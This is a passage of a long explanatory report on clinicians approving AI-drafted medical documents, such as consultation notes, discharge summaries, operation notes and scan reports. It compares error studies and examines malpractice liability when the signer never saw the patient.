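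The clinicians who saw the patients next were in a better position to check AMIE's work than an absent signer, because they had the patient in front of them. Several said in interviews that AMIE had changed the appointment from gathering information to verifying it. They could also examine the patient and consult the health record, which AMIE could not do. Raters found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's, though similar in safety.

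That second chance mattered because some clinicians had not read the AI's material. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed (27%), clinicians reported having had no chance to look at the transcript or summary before the appointment, partly because research staff had to email the documents. A clinician who is about to see the patient can start again from the beginning, but if a doctor who only approves the draft has not read the transcript, nobody may notice the draft's errors.

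### When the AI can see the patient

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the newest version of Google's AMIE, which consults by video, with its text version and with ten primary care doctors who also consulted by video. Patient actors played 100 scenarios with each version of AMIE and 100 with the doctors as a group, making 300 consultations. Twenty other doctors then scored the consultations from recordings, transcripts and the written conclusions.

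The video AI scored 83% overall and the doctors 68%. The gap was widest for observation and physical examination, where the AI scored 74% and the doctors 47%, largely because the doctors relied on questions and seldom asked patients to perform movements on camera. A clinician's presence at a consultation therefore doesn't guarantee that they observe the patient closely. The comparison is limited because the patients were actors without real illnesses and the doctors had to keep their own cameras off.

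Video adds information to an AI consultation that the transcript does not capture. One actor moved the left knee when the examination called for the right, and the AI did not notice. A transcript might contain only the instruction and the patient's reply. If the AI then recorded a normal right knee, a reviewer who had only the transcript would have no reason to question the finding.

Here, however, the absent doctors caught the mistake because they had a full recording rather than just a transcript. This is limited but useful evidence that doctors can check a consultation they did not attend if they have a full recording. But these doctors were scoring each consultation against a checklist, which is slower and more deliberate than approving a note between other tasks.

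The system is weak on signs that would not show in text. In automated tests on short clips, it succeeded only 3% of the time with nystagmus (involuntary flickering of the eyes), 24% with tremor and 29% with mood and facial expression. A reviewer would need to watch the video to find such signs, and even then the picture might be too poor to show them.

Nagda and colleagues did not test whether a doctor could safely approve the video AI's drafts afterwards. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, say that studies with real patients must come before any conclusions about the system's use in practice. They also mention a nationwide randomised study of AI in virtual care that Google is running with the telehealth company Included Health.

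### Services that already use remote approval

Akido's street medicine programme is the clearest example of doctors approving AI-led consultations without meeting the patient. The company also uses Scope AI in its clinics, where a medical assistant does the outreach worker's job. According to HIT Consultant (2025), Scope AI's report includes a detailed justification as well as the diagnosis and treatment plan. The doctor therefore receives an argument for the AI's conclusion along with the history, much as g-AMIE's reviewers did.

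The doctor may step in sooner in the clinics than in street medicine. Web Summit's *Solving humanity’s healthcare crisis means turning to AI* describes the clinic doctors as reviewing the plan "in real-time". If the patient is still in the building, the doctor can send the assistant back with a question. But a doctor who reads the plan during the visit may not have spoken to the patient.

Web Summit also reports that doctors can see four times as many patients a day. This would leave a doctor about a quarter of the previous time for each patient, whereas g-AMIE's reviewers needed about 60% of the time a text consultation takes. These figures are not directly comparable, because Akido's software also takes over paperwork that doctors used to do after a visit. Still, anyone who wants to adopt the model should ask how long its doctors spend on each draft and how many errors remain after approval,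 since the number of patients seen measures neither.

Other services put the patient in contact with a clinician before any treatment. At K Health, a virtual care company, a chatbot takes the history and suggests diagnoses and treatments. According to Vedadi and colleagues, licensed clinicians then review the transcript and interact with the patient, and the company issues no prescription without a physician's review. Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, offers an app in which an AI asks the patient an average of 25 questions in five minutes. The patient can then start a video visit with a doctor. In both services, the clinician can ask about anything the AI missed.

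Doctors' oversight of Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, falls between live supervision and later approval. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. The doctor then reviews the whole transcript and writes the patient a summary. Alan keeps high-risk conversations away from Mo. This arrangement lets a doctor intervene while the patient is still online, but a doctor must be available throughout the day.

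### The missing comparison

The existing figures cannot be compared directly. The physicians in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reported errors in draft notes of their own spoken consultations, and the number they missed is unknown. Google's reviewers judged text chats with actors, and Biro's doctors judged replies to messages. A difference between these results could come from the task, the software or the definition of an error as easily as from whether the doctor attended the consultation.

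A trial could separate these effects by giving different reviewers the same drafts. It would need face-to-face consultations with a physical examination, because a text chat removes most of the advantage of having been there. Patient actors could supply known histories and simulate signs such as tenderness. An ambient scribe would draft each note, and researchers would add errors of several kinds: a wrong dose, an omitted symptom, an invented examination and a missing finding that the doctor had never said aloud. Each draft would then go to three reviewers:

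- the clinician who conducted the consultation, assigned at random to review it either within minutes or at the end of the day
- an absent clinician with the draft and the patient's chart
- another absent clinician who also had the full recording and transcript

All three should have similar experience and know that an AI wrote the draft. The main result would be the share of serious errors left in each note at sign-off. The trial should also record how long each review took and count the correct statements that reviewers changed for the worse, as g-AMIE's reviewers did with some diagnoses. It would need to report results by type of error, because an average could hide a type that one group nearly always missed.

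If absent clinicians missed two thirds of the errors, as Biro's doctors did, and present clinicians missed half, such a trial would need only about 140 planted errors per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In practice it would need somewhat more, because reviews by the same doctor tend to be similar.

A health system that keeps recordings of its consultations could start by having physicians assess AI drafts of their own consultations, as they did at UC Davis, and having a colleague who was not there assess the same drafts with the same form. A third clinician could then check both assessments against the audio. The audio would not settle disagreements about examination findings that nobody said aloud, but the check would show how many of the other errors each reader had missed.

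## Does the answer change for discharge summaries, operation notes and scan reports?

The answer depends on how much evidence remains to check the draft against. A radiologist can sign an AI-drafted X-ray report without having been at the scan, because the images can still be checked. An operation leaves less evidence, and US hospital rules require the surgeon to sign the report. Discharge summaries fall in between, because every signer relies on the chart for some of the stay, and a signer who never met the patient relies on the chart for nearly all of the stay.

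### Who signs a discharge summary

Before AI could draft discharge summaries, doctors were already completing them for patients they had not met. *Before you go*, advice for new doctors from the UK medical defence organisation MDDUS, describes being asked while on call to complete discharge forms for patients "you have either never met or know very little about". In a University of East Anglia thesis on how junior hospital doctors prepare these summaries, Yemm found that knowing too little about the patient was one of the main barriers, along with lack of time and training.

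A large proportion of the summaries in Yemm's research were inaccurate, but the proportion fell when a pharmacist checked them. The pharmacist had probably missed most of the bedside conversations too, but hospitals record which medicines a patient was given, so a careful reader can correct a medicines list without having met the patient.

An accurate draft can also go out of date. Pulse Today reported a case from HSSIB, which investigates safety in England's health service. A doctor drafted a patient's discharge summary before a bile-duct procedure, and nobody updated it afterwards. The patient went home, developed pain and saw a GP, who did not know about the procedure or that it could cause pancreatitis. The patient died of pancreatitis. An AI tool that drafts summaries before the day of discharge could leave the same gap. To notice it, the signer would need to read what had been added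 to the chart since the draft, but would not need to have been at the procedure.

### AI-drafted and doctor-written summaries compared

Three studies have compared AI summaries with the ones doctors had written, and they disagree about which are safer.

Three studies compared discharge summaries written by AI with ones written by clinicians. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of the summary from the patient's notes for 100 UCSF stays of three to six days. Fourteen hospital doctors then checked both versions against all the notes without knowing which was which. In London, Goldsmith and colleagues used the smaller GPT-4o mini on records from five hospitals. According to Imperial College London, 12 doctors who routinely write discharge summaries judged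 1,294 of them, half written by the AI and half by clinicians. Yesil (2026) gives the harm figures for this study in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) covered 292 stays at a Dutch teaching hospital.

| Study | Measure | AI summaries | Doctors' summaries |
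|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Williams and colleagues | Average potential for harm, from 0 to 7 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Imperial College London | Reviewer would sign with minor changes at most | 92% | 70% |
| Yesil, on the London study | Scored 3 or more for potential harm from missing or wrong information | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Yesil, on the London study | Scored 3 or more for potential harm in requested actions and plans | 26.8% | 51.5% |
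| Mehri and colleagues | Both reviewers would trust it for routine use | 85.3% | 95.5% |

The AI may have done better in London partly because the doctors' summaries there were worse. In the UK, the most junior doctors commonly write discharge summaries. The London study also compared summaries of different stays, while the other two studies compared two summaries of the same stay. All three studies used models that are now old, and current ones may well make fewer errors.

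The London reviewers were in much the same position as absent signers, since they were reading records of stays from 2022 and 2023. They would have signed 92% of the AI summaries with minor changes at most, but 26.2% scored 3 or more for potential harm. At least 18% were therefore both ready or nearly ready to sign and potentially harmful. This can happen because correcting a wrong dose, for example, is a minor edit. A high approval rate is therefore safe only if the signer finds such errors and corrects them.

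### What doctors know that the chart lacks

At UCSF, the AI's summaries contained more errors than the doctors' did, mostly because they left more out. They averaged 1.75 omissions each, compared with 0.86 in the doctors' summaries. Reviewers thought 11 errors could cause permanent harm, and 10 of those were omissions, five by the AI and five by doctors.

Invented content was about equally common in AI and doctors' summaries, at 0.23 and 0.31 instances per summary. The doctors' figure is surprising because they had looked after the patients. Williams and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have known something new at discharge that wasn't in the notes, although they could also have misremembered. A reviewer with only the chart cannot tell which happened. If a doctor had arranged at the bedside that morning for the patient's daughter to give the injections, and mentioned this only in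 the summary, the study would have counted a true and useful statement as invented.

This way of scoring favours the AI, which can only use the notes, and it hides some of what a clinician who was present contributes. A signer who was absent could make the same mistake in practice by deleting a correct statement because the chart does not support it.

The Dutch reviewers had even less to check against, since they saw the two summaries but not the full record. They reported no invented content in any of the AI's versions, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because a plausible invention is hard to spot without the record. Mehri and colleagues point out that GPs often read summaries without the full record too. The reviewers could still notice missing content, much as a reader could notice that the consultation note in the Fox census had no diagnosis. They gave 20 AI summaries two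 points or fewer out of five for completeness, most often because the course of the illness or the management plan was missing.

### How well doctors correct the drafts

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) came close to testing a signer who was absent from the patient's care in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. Ten trainee doctors at NYU Langone Health in New York edited summaries of 100 hospital stays. For each patient, they had ten minutes to read the chart, then three minutes to improve each of two summaries, one written by AI and the other by the patient's own clinicians. The trainees did not know which summary was the AI's.

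The trainees changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the clinicians' text. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions and found that the AI-drafted ones were more complete but had slightly more invented content. They rated the clinician-written version as having less invented content in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI-drafted version as having less in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the differences were small.

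A clinician who had treated the patient wrote one version, and an outsider then edited it. For the other, the people who had been there contributed only the original notes. That difference could explain the extra invented content, but so could the software. The models could not read a whole chart at once, so the tool worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Small and colleagues say newer models no longer need this workaround.

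Having seen the patient doesn't guarantee a good check either. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a children's emergency department, where the doctor who discharges a child has usually examined them. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only six of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. PE, for example, can mean pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) or physical examination. A doctor who knows which was meant may not notice that the draft has the wrong one. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential, but a trial with only 58 AI-assisted cases could easily have missed a rare serious error.

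Editing can also remove useful content. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reported on a South Korean study in which six emergency doctors worked on notes for 50 cases. The AI drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness before the doctors edited them and 4.23 afterwards, compared with 4.03 for notes the doctors wrote from scratch. The drop was small, but g-AMIE's reviewers also made some good drafts worse.

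Hospital doctors at Stanford tried a tool that drafted a new discharge summary every night of a patient's stay. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the doctors used its text for 57% of discharges over ten weeks. They gave feedback on 100 summaries, noting omissions in 25 and invented content in two. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm even if left unedited. The doctors chose which summaries to comment on and had used most of them, so the drafts they rejected may have been worse.

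Some of the omissions left it unclear that doctors were still considering more than one diagnosis. The researchers said doctors could identify the omissions on review, but these doctors were looking after the patients. An on-call doctor who had not met the patient would have to rely on the notes, and a colleague may never have recorded the uncertainty there.

The time savings were small, and in both studies they could have been due to chance. The Stanford doctors saved an average of 2.9 minutes per summary, though nearly a third of them believed they had saved more than 15 minutes. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial in Kyoto with simulated records, doctors who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner than those who wrote their own. A hospital that hopes to save much more time should check whether its signers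 are still reading the chart.

### Doctors' concerns about an NHS tool

Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London has used an AI discharge summary tool since August 2025, and the NHS plans to offer it nationally through its Federated Data Platform, which links data from different hospital systems. Doctors' objections appeared in the medical press from February 2026, in *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026) and apparently also in The BMJ's *Doctors raise safety concerns over Palantir linked AI tool in hospitals* (2026). Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) set them out in March.

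The platform's advisory group first raised concerns at a meeting in September 2025, after seeing a demonstration of the tool. Members warned that it could lose clinically relevant information, and asked whether the UK medicines regulator had classified it as a medical device. The platform's team replied that the tool supports clinical judgement and has several validation steps to reduce information loss. The Royal College of GPs, which belongs to the group, wants an independent evaluation to show that the tool is at least as safe as the current process, including in high-pressure settings. The British Medical Association said it had been assured that a human would sign off each summary, but it was still worried about how quickly the NHS was introducing the tool.

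GPs have good reason to press this point, since they act on the summaries and usually can't see the hospital chart. The London study does not settle the matter, because it tested a different tool, and on old records rather than in a working ward.

By April 2026, the tool was a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*. EMJ also reports that the practitioner responsible for the patient must fully review each document, but that practitioner may know little about the patient. For example, an on-call doctor covering four wards is responsible for every patient on them that night, including those he or she has never met.

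### Operation notes and the surgeon's signature

The US rule for operations is stricter than the general rule on signatures. Under 42 CFR 482.51, an operative report must describe the techniques, the findings and any tissue removed or altered. Someone must write or dictate it immediately after surgery, and the surgeon must sign it. A signature from a colleague who only evaluated the operation afterwards would not meet this requirement.

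The rule doesn't explicitly require the surgeon to compose the report, so an AI draft that the surgeon checks and signs would seem to comply. Because the report is due immediately, the surgeon's memory also has far less time to fade than under the general rule, which allows 30 days.

A practical reason to want the surgeon's signature is that the surgeon knows things a recording would miss. Surgeons perform keyhole and robotic operations using a camera, and a recording would let another surgeon check much of the report. In a gallbladder removal, for example, it should show which structures the surgeon clipped and cut, and in what order. But it would not show why the surgeon abandoned the first plan, what happened while the camera was out of the body for cleaning, or how the tissue felt. Open surgery may not be recorded at all.

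Some statements in an operation note can be checked against other sources. The laboratory examines the tissue, the anaesthetist keeps a separate record, and staff log the serial numbers of implants. A clinician who missed the operation could confirm all of these statements but couldn't vouch for the account of the operation.

Routine operations carry a particular risk because their reports are so similar. An AI model that has learned what usually happens could record a standard step that the surgeon skipped. The surgeon would notice the error if he or she read that sentence, but a colleague would find nothing odd in it, just as nobody reading the emergency notes in Berdahl's study would have doubted a normal ear examination.

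### Automated endoscopy reports

In endoscopy, software has begun to write parts of the report from the video. *First global consensus sets rules for AI in endoscopy* (Silva, 2025) describes a World Endoscopy Organization statement that covers these semi-automated reports. Some of the software also calculates how much of the bowel lining the doctor examined and how long the effective inspection lasted.

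Having been present at a procedure helps a doctor check only some of the statements in the report. The doctor who performed an endoscopy can say from memory whether there was a polyp and what they did about it, but not whether the camera covered 90% of the lining. For that figure, the signer has to trust the software or check the recording, and a colleague could check the recording equally well. Automated measurement adds more figures of this kind to reports.

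The panel wants these measures tested against outcomes that matter to patients, such as missed lesions, before doctors rely on them. It also warns that errors in automated reports could get into clinical or regulatory documents, and calls for specialists from several fields to define the limits of such tools and who is responsible for them.

### Scan reports

A radiographer usually takes an X-ray, and a radiologist reads it later, often in another room or building. This is accepted practice. Under US hospital rules (42 CFR 482.26), the radiologist or other practitioner signs the reports of his or her own interpretations, so the signer must have interpreted the images. A radiologist who approved an AI draft without opening the images would be signing somebody else's interpretation, even if he or she had been present for the scan.

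ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study in which seven chest radiologists judged reports on X-rays from 1,539 people. They found 88.4% of the AI's reports acceptable with no more than minor revision, compared with 89.2% of radiologists' reports. They found 66.8% of the AI's reports and 75.7% of the radiologists' acceptable without any revision. These comparisons exclude intensive care patients, who had no radiologists' reports.

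The AI found 81.2% of the abnormalities that needed follow-up, against 59.4% in the radiologists' reports, but it correctly cleared only 81.0% of the people without one, against 93.6%. If 100 out of 1,000 people had such an abnormality, the AI would find 81 of them at these rates and the radiologists 59. The AI would also raise about 171 false alarms, compared with 58. A radiologist who checks each draft against the image could keep the extra findings and dismiss many of the false alarms, which would stay in the report if the radiologist simply trusted the draft.

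Other results for chest X-rays are similar. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, cites a large study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They judged that a finding was missing from 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports. Both acceptance rates were lower in this study, so its readers probably applied a tougher standard.

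These figures also bear on whether a hospital could issue AI reports without a radiologist's signature. The stricter standard applies here, because nobody would make even the minor revisions. By that standard, a chest radiologist wanted to change something in a third of the AI's reports and a quarter of the radiologists' own. The radiologists' own rate weakens the case against unsigned reports. The false alarms are a stronger objection, since each could mean another scan for a healthy person. Most of the radiologists surveyed did not think the AI's reports were reliable enough to replace theirs. In a US hospital, an unsigned report would also seem to break the general rule on authentication.

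*Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison between the radiologists who first read a scan and others who came to it later. The study used 200 CT reports from a US cancer centre. For each report, software from Rad AI, where several of the researchers work, wrote a new impression, which is the report's short conclusion. The four radiologists who had written the original reports rated their own impressions as slightly more complete than the AI's, but three other radiologists saw no meaningful difference.

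The original radiologists may have noticed that something they thought important was missing. They may also have recognised and preferred their own style, even though the impressions were unlabelled. The gap was small, and much smaller than one would expect between a doctor who had examined a patient and a colleague who had not.

### When a complete record can stand in for presence

The more fully the source record covers the contents of a report, the less it matters whether the signer was present. A chart can run to hundreds of pages and still omit a conversation that the summary describes, so coverage has to be judged against the report's own statements.

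| Report | What a later reader can check | What may depend on someone who was there |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | Notes, test results and drug orders | Doubts and reasons nobody wrote down, and what staff told the patient |
| Note of a keyhole operation, with video | Steps and findings on camera | How the tissue felt, why the plan changed, and events off camera |
| Note of an open operation, without video | Laboratory, implant and anaesthetic records | Most of what the surgeon saw and did |
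| Chest X-ray or CT report | The images | The patient's condition at the time, and anything on the skin that cast a shadow |
| Ultrasound report | The images the operator saved | Anything the operator saw but did not save |

Even an X-ray doesn't contain everything a radiologist needs to interpret it. Any radiologist can check that an image shows a pale patch in the lower left lung, but diagnosing pneumonia depends partly on whether the patient has a fever and a cough. The radiologist normally learns about these symptoms from the request form or the chart. If an AI scribe left the fever out of the consultation note, the radiologist could describe the image accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion.

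A braid of hair or a button can cast a shadow that looks like something in the lung, and the radiographer who positioned the patient might know at once what it was. So presence at a scan has some value, but the person who was present seldom signs the report. Radiologists manage because they can telephone or ask for another image.

Ultrasound is a harder case because the operator moves the probe, watches a live picture and saves only some of the images. If the operator misses a small tumour, a radiologist who reviews the saved images may be unable to find it. An AI-drafted ultrasound report therefore needs more input from the operator than an AI-drafted CT report, even though a radiologist may sign both.

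A complete record can also be too long to use. Williams and colleagues excluded hospital stays whose notes ran to more than 31,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words), because the model they had first planned to use could not process more. Notes of that length would take a doctor well over an hour to read, and the trainees in New York had ten minutes per chart. In ten minutes, a signer who was not at the consultation can check the statements in a draft that seem doubtful against a long chart, but has little chance of noticing what the draft left out.

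## Who is accountable when an absent clinician signs?

In the US, patients can sue the clinician who signed an AI-drafted note if an error in it harms them, and the clinician's absence from the consultation is not in itself a defence. The hospital may share the liability. The software company might too, though lawyers expect claims against it to be harder to win.

These answers rest mostly on older cases about supervision and record-keeping. In September, Brady (2026) reported in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that no malpractice claim over an AI scribe had yet become public. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, cautioned that there may be claims that haven't been made public. Claims often settle privately, which leaves no judgment for others to read.

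Accountability can mean having to pay compensation for harm or losing a licence over it. It can also mean being able to explain what happened. A doctor who was at the consultation can usually be held accountable in both senses, but an absent signer may have to pay compensation for an error they can't explain.

### Doctors who never saw the patient

According to Unutzer's *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, a patient suing for malpractice in the US generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the law compensates that injury. Courts across the country have held that doctors have a duty to keep competent records, and that a bad record can cause an injury such as an operation on the wrong site. These principles are settled, though the details differ between states. Unutzer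 also argues that using an AI scribe does not change who is responsible. This argument is commentary based on a sensible reading of the older cases, and appeal courts have hardly dealt with the technology.

An absent signer would probably argue that the patient was not theirs, or that they had done all the checking a signature requires. A New York appeal court considered the second argument in *Almonte v Shaukat* (summarised in New York Appellate Digest, 2022). A woman with a lump in her breast said staff had called it a cyst and sent her home without follow-up instructions. The staff said they had given her instructions. Several months later she learned she had stage IV breast cancer.

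Dr Shaukat had cosigned the physician assistant's chart. Her expert witness called cosigning "a customary administrative function in major accredited hospitals". The patient's expert replied that a cosigner must review the assistant's work, and that Shaukat should have noticed deficiencies in the chart and had the patient called back for imaging. The court sent the disagreement to trial without finding Shaukat negligent, so the case sets no general US rule on how closely a cosigner must read.

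The patient's expert criticised Shaukat for missing something in the chart, which someone who was not there could have caught by reading it. An absent cosigner could not have settled the separate dispute over what staff had told the patient when she left.

In the 2006 Florida case *Husak v. Siegal*, an absent doctor's access to the complete record counted against him. According to MDedge, the court dropped a nurse practitioner from the lawsuit because she had given her supervising doctor all the information he needed. He had not looked at the chart, although his agreement with her required it. If a hospital gives absent signers a full transcript and they never open it, the signers may therefore be in a worse position.

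Consultant360 describes a claim against a doctor over a contaminated wound. He had not seen the patient and might not have seen the chart until weeks later. Asked about the nurse practitioner's description of the wound, he answered that if it was in the chart, "then I assume I must have seen it". His lawyer asked the judge to dismiss the claim, but the judge refused, and both clinicians settled. This is an anonymised teaching case and sets no precedent, but many people who sign dozens of notes a day would have to answer as he did.

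Kusterbeck reports on an analysis of 144 malpractice cases from 1985 to 2020 involving nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The researchers found that a supervising emergency doctor is likely to be named as a co-defendant even without having seen or heard about the patient. The doctor may not lose the case, but being named can still mean years of worry and legal work.

In cases like these, the doctor's duty comes largely from supervising the person who saw the patient. A colleague who signs a stranger's notes to clear a backlog has no such supervisory role and could argue that they owed the patient no duty. The signature might then be the patient's best evidence that the colleague took on some responsibility.

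Absent doctors can also face consequences outside malpractice law. LSU Law's *Supervising Medical Students and Residents* warns that improper delegation to trainees can lead to a review of the supervisor's licence and even a criminal investigation. That warning is about who provides the care, and a doctor could delegate properly and still sign the note carelessly.

Billing is a more direct risk for signers. In *Will Supervising EP Be Named in Claim Against PA?*, a lawyer describes hospitals that commit fraud by charging for a physician's visit when only a physician assistant examined the patient. AI scribes can add to this risk if they write in the first person, because a statement such as "I examined the abdomen" may be false if a colleague signs it instead of the treating doctor.

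### The case for requiring presence

An absent signer vouches for events they cannot confirm, and a hostile lawyer could exploit this. In *The hidden liability of ambient AI*, published by Becker's ASC, a doctor named Daniels imagines a trial five years from now over a note containing the nonsensical phrase "427 years". The doctor on the stand blames the AI, and the lawyer asks what else in the note is untrue. Unlike someone who had only the draft, a doctor who had been at the consultation could at least reply that they had checked the rest against their memory that day.

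Hardly anyone remembers an ordinary appointment after five years, so an absent signer who compared the note with the recording, and documented the check at the time, might make a better witness than a clinician who was present. That depends on some proof of the check surviving, and the legal status of recordings is unsettled.

In August 2026, a trial judge in Washington state ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that a patient had no right to an AI scribe's recording of her telehealth visit (Henry, *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, American Medical Association). The judge found that the clinic used the recording to help doctors prepare the written record, an "administrative purpose" that the state's medical records law exempts from patients' right of access.

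The AMA supported the clinic and also argues that recordings, like dictation and handwritten notes, should be protected from disclosure in lawsuits. The ruling concerns only patients' access under one state's law and does not bind courts elsewhere. If courts accepted the AMA's wider argument, patients would struggle to show that an absent signer could have caught an error by listening, and signers who had listened carefully would lose their best evidence.

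Another argument for presence is that the note then carries the name of someone who knows what happened. A GP who doubts an entry will telephone the doctor whose name is on it, and an absent signer may not know who spoke to the patient. With AI drafting, it may also be impossible, months later, to tell which sentences the software wrote and which the treating doctor corrected. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, published in August 2026, notes that there are no established standards for audit trails of how clinical notes are generated.

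A hospital can largely fix this by recording the names of everyone involved, as it already does when a supervisor countersigns a trainee's entry. That works less well for an AI-led intake like Akido's. The other person named would be an outreach worker, who could repeat what the patient said but might not know whether an important question had been missed.

Defenders of presence also object that absent signers take the blame for errors they have little power to prevent. In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) write that vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service and institutions point to the vendors' certifications, while clinicians remain the licensed signatories. They advise against tools that shift liability to clinicians without giving them meaningful control, unless formal evidence and governance support their use. A doctor who did not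 hear the conversation and cannot replay it has very little control over whether the note is right.

Liability could give signers a reason to demand better conditions, such as more time and access to the recording. A senior consultant might be able to refuse to sign without them, but an intern whose team expects the ward round's notes by noon probably could not. Doctors who were present at the consultation don't control everything either, since they seldom chose the software or the length of the clinic. The objection is therefore stronger against signing without time or a source record than against absence itself.

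### The case for allowing absence

Supervisors already answer for care they did not witness. A lawyer in *Never even saw the patient?* (2013) warns doctors against assuming they can't be liable for the negligence of a trainee or nurse practitioner whose patient they never examined. If the law lets a senior doctor take responsibility for a trainee's examination, it may seem odd to forbid the same doctor from taking responsibility for a software-drafted report of that examination.

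Supervision is a poor precedent for remote approval of an AI-led interview, because supervisors rely on a person they can question. Castro (2026) writes in *AI in clinical documentation* that an AI system "cannot hold a license, carry malpractice insurance, or testify in court". Supervision is a good precedent when a senior doctor countersigns an AI-drafted note after a trainee has seen the patient, because the doctor can still ask the trainee about the consultation and a court can later question them both.

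The precedent also does not show that absent supervisors prevent errors, because a liability rule determines who pays after something goes wrong. The doctor in the wound case was accountable for the patient's care but may not have opened the chart for weeks.

A second argument for letting a clinician who missed the consultation sign is that a report with a named reviewer is better than an unsigned or late one. Suppose a doctor changes a patient's dose of a blood thinner on Friday and then falls ill. If the draft waits two weeks for her return, the GP may keep prescribing the old dose. A colleague who signs on Monday can notice an implausible dose, telephone the patient and give the GP someone to contact.

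However, the GP needs the information more than the signature. The colleague could send the draft with a clear statement that nobody who was at the consultation has confirmed it. If the colleague signed it in the ordinary way, the GP would not get that warning and might trust the new dose more than he should. The argument from delay therefore supports letting a colleague release the information, but it does not show that the colleague should vouch for all of it.

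A second reader may also notice what a note's author overlooked. One of the most popular comments in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* came from a clinician who was excited about a new AI scribe "until I read some of my partners' notes", and decided to stay with dictation. That clinician presumably did not attend the partners' consultations but could still see that the notes were poor.

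However, an outsider can spot poor writing more easily than a false statement. The doctors in Biro's study were also seeing the drafts for the first time, and they missed two thirds of the planted errors. A second signature can do harm if each signer assumes that the other has read the note properly. The value of a fresh reader is a good reason to add an absent reviewer, but a poor reason to let that reviewer replace the doctor who was at the consultation.

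### Does AI drafting create new ambiguity?

Sun, Miller and Hull (2025), in *Charting the ethical landscape of generative AI-augmented clinical documentation*, worried that the opacity of AI systems leaves a gap in accountability. They called for measures to address liability when AI harms patients. They also wanted hospitals to keep the transcripts that AI-drafted documents are based on for a set period, so clinicians or patients could check them.

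Richard Armitage, of the University of Nottingham's medical school, thinks most of this is unnecessary. In *Response to Sun and Colleagues* (2025), he limits his argument to AI that summarises clinicians' notes or their conversations with patients. He argues that clinicians review, edit and approve these summaries and remain accountable for them, just as they are for documents they produce without AI, and concludes that this kind of AI drafting creates no new ambiguity about accountability.

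Many hospital leaders seem to hold the clinician responsible. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Who owns ambient AI documentation errors?* (2026), most of the chief medical information officers Becker's interviewed saw the clinician as the final checkpoint before information enters the record.

But some of Armitage's reassurances assume that the clinician was at the consultation. Sun and colleagues feared that AI drafts would play down the most important points of a visit. Armitage answers that this will not happen because the visit was "conducted by the same clinician" who reviews the draft. He also relies on a clinician who "knows the patient" when he discusses how simply a document should be worded. A clinician who signs without having been at the visit may not meet either condition.

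The legal part of his argument still holds without that premise. A named person has approved the document, and older cases suggest that a court could hold that person accountable whether or not they saw the patient. But it no longer follows that the approval makes the document accurate, because a signer who does not know which points mattered most cannot restore them from the draft alone.

Armitage partly answers this when he also says that clinicians can compare a summary with its source. This works fairly well for discharge summaries, because hospitals routinely keep the notes behind them. For conversations, however, he argues that nobody needs to keep the transcript, since doctors who write their own summaries have never had one. But those doctors remember the conversation, and an absent clinician doesn't. If the hospital deletes the transcript before the absent clinician reviews the draft,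 they have neither a transcript nor a memory of the conversation to check it against.

His position is consistent as long as somebody compares the draft with the transcript before the transcript is deleted. Even then, a patient who disputed the note a month later would have nothing to compare it with, and would have to ask a signer who had never heard the conversation. This problem is new, because when doctors wrote notes from memory, the author was almost always someone who could answer questions about them.

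### Why liability may not make signers read

Armitage also assumes that signers review and edit the drafts. In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, Atiku and Olakotan found clinicians who doubted this. They analysed 484 comments from 120 Reddit threads, posted between October 2020 and February 2026, mostly in communities for doctors. They concluded that the signature serves as a "legal shock absorber", which leaves the individual clinician liable for failures that the institution and its technology helped to cause.

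One commenter blamed the way clinicians are paid: "Proofreading is disincentivized in any model that rewards productivity above everything else." Another left most of the AI scribe's assessments and plans unedited. A third thought anyone particular about their notes would spend about as long correcting a draft as writing one.

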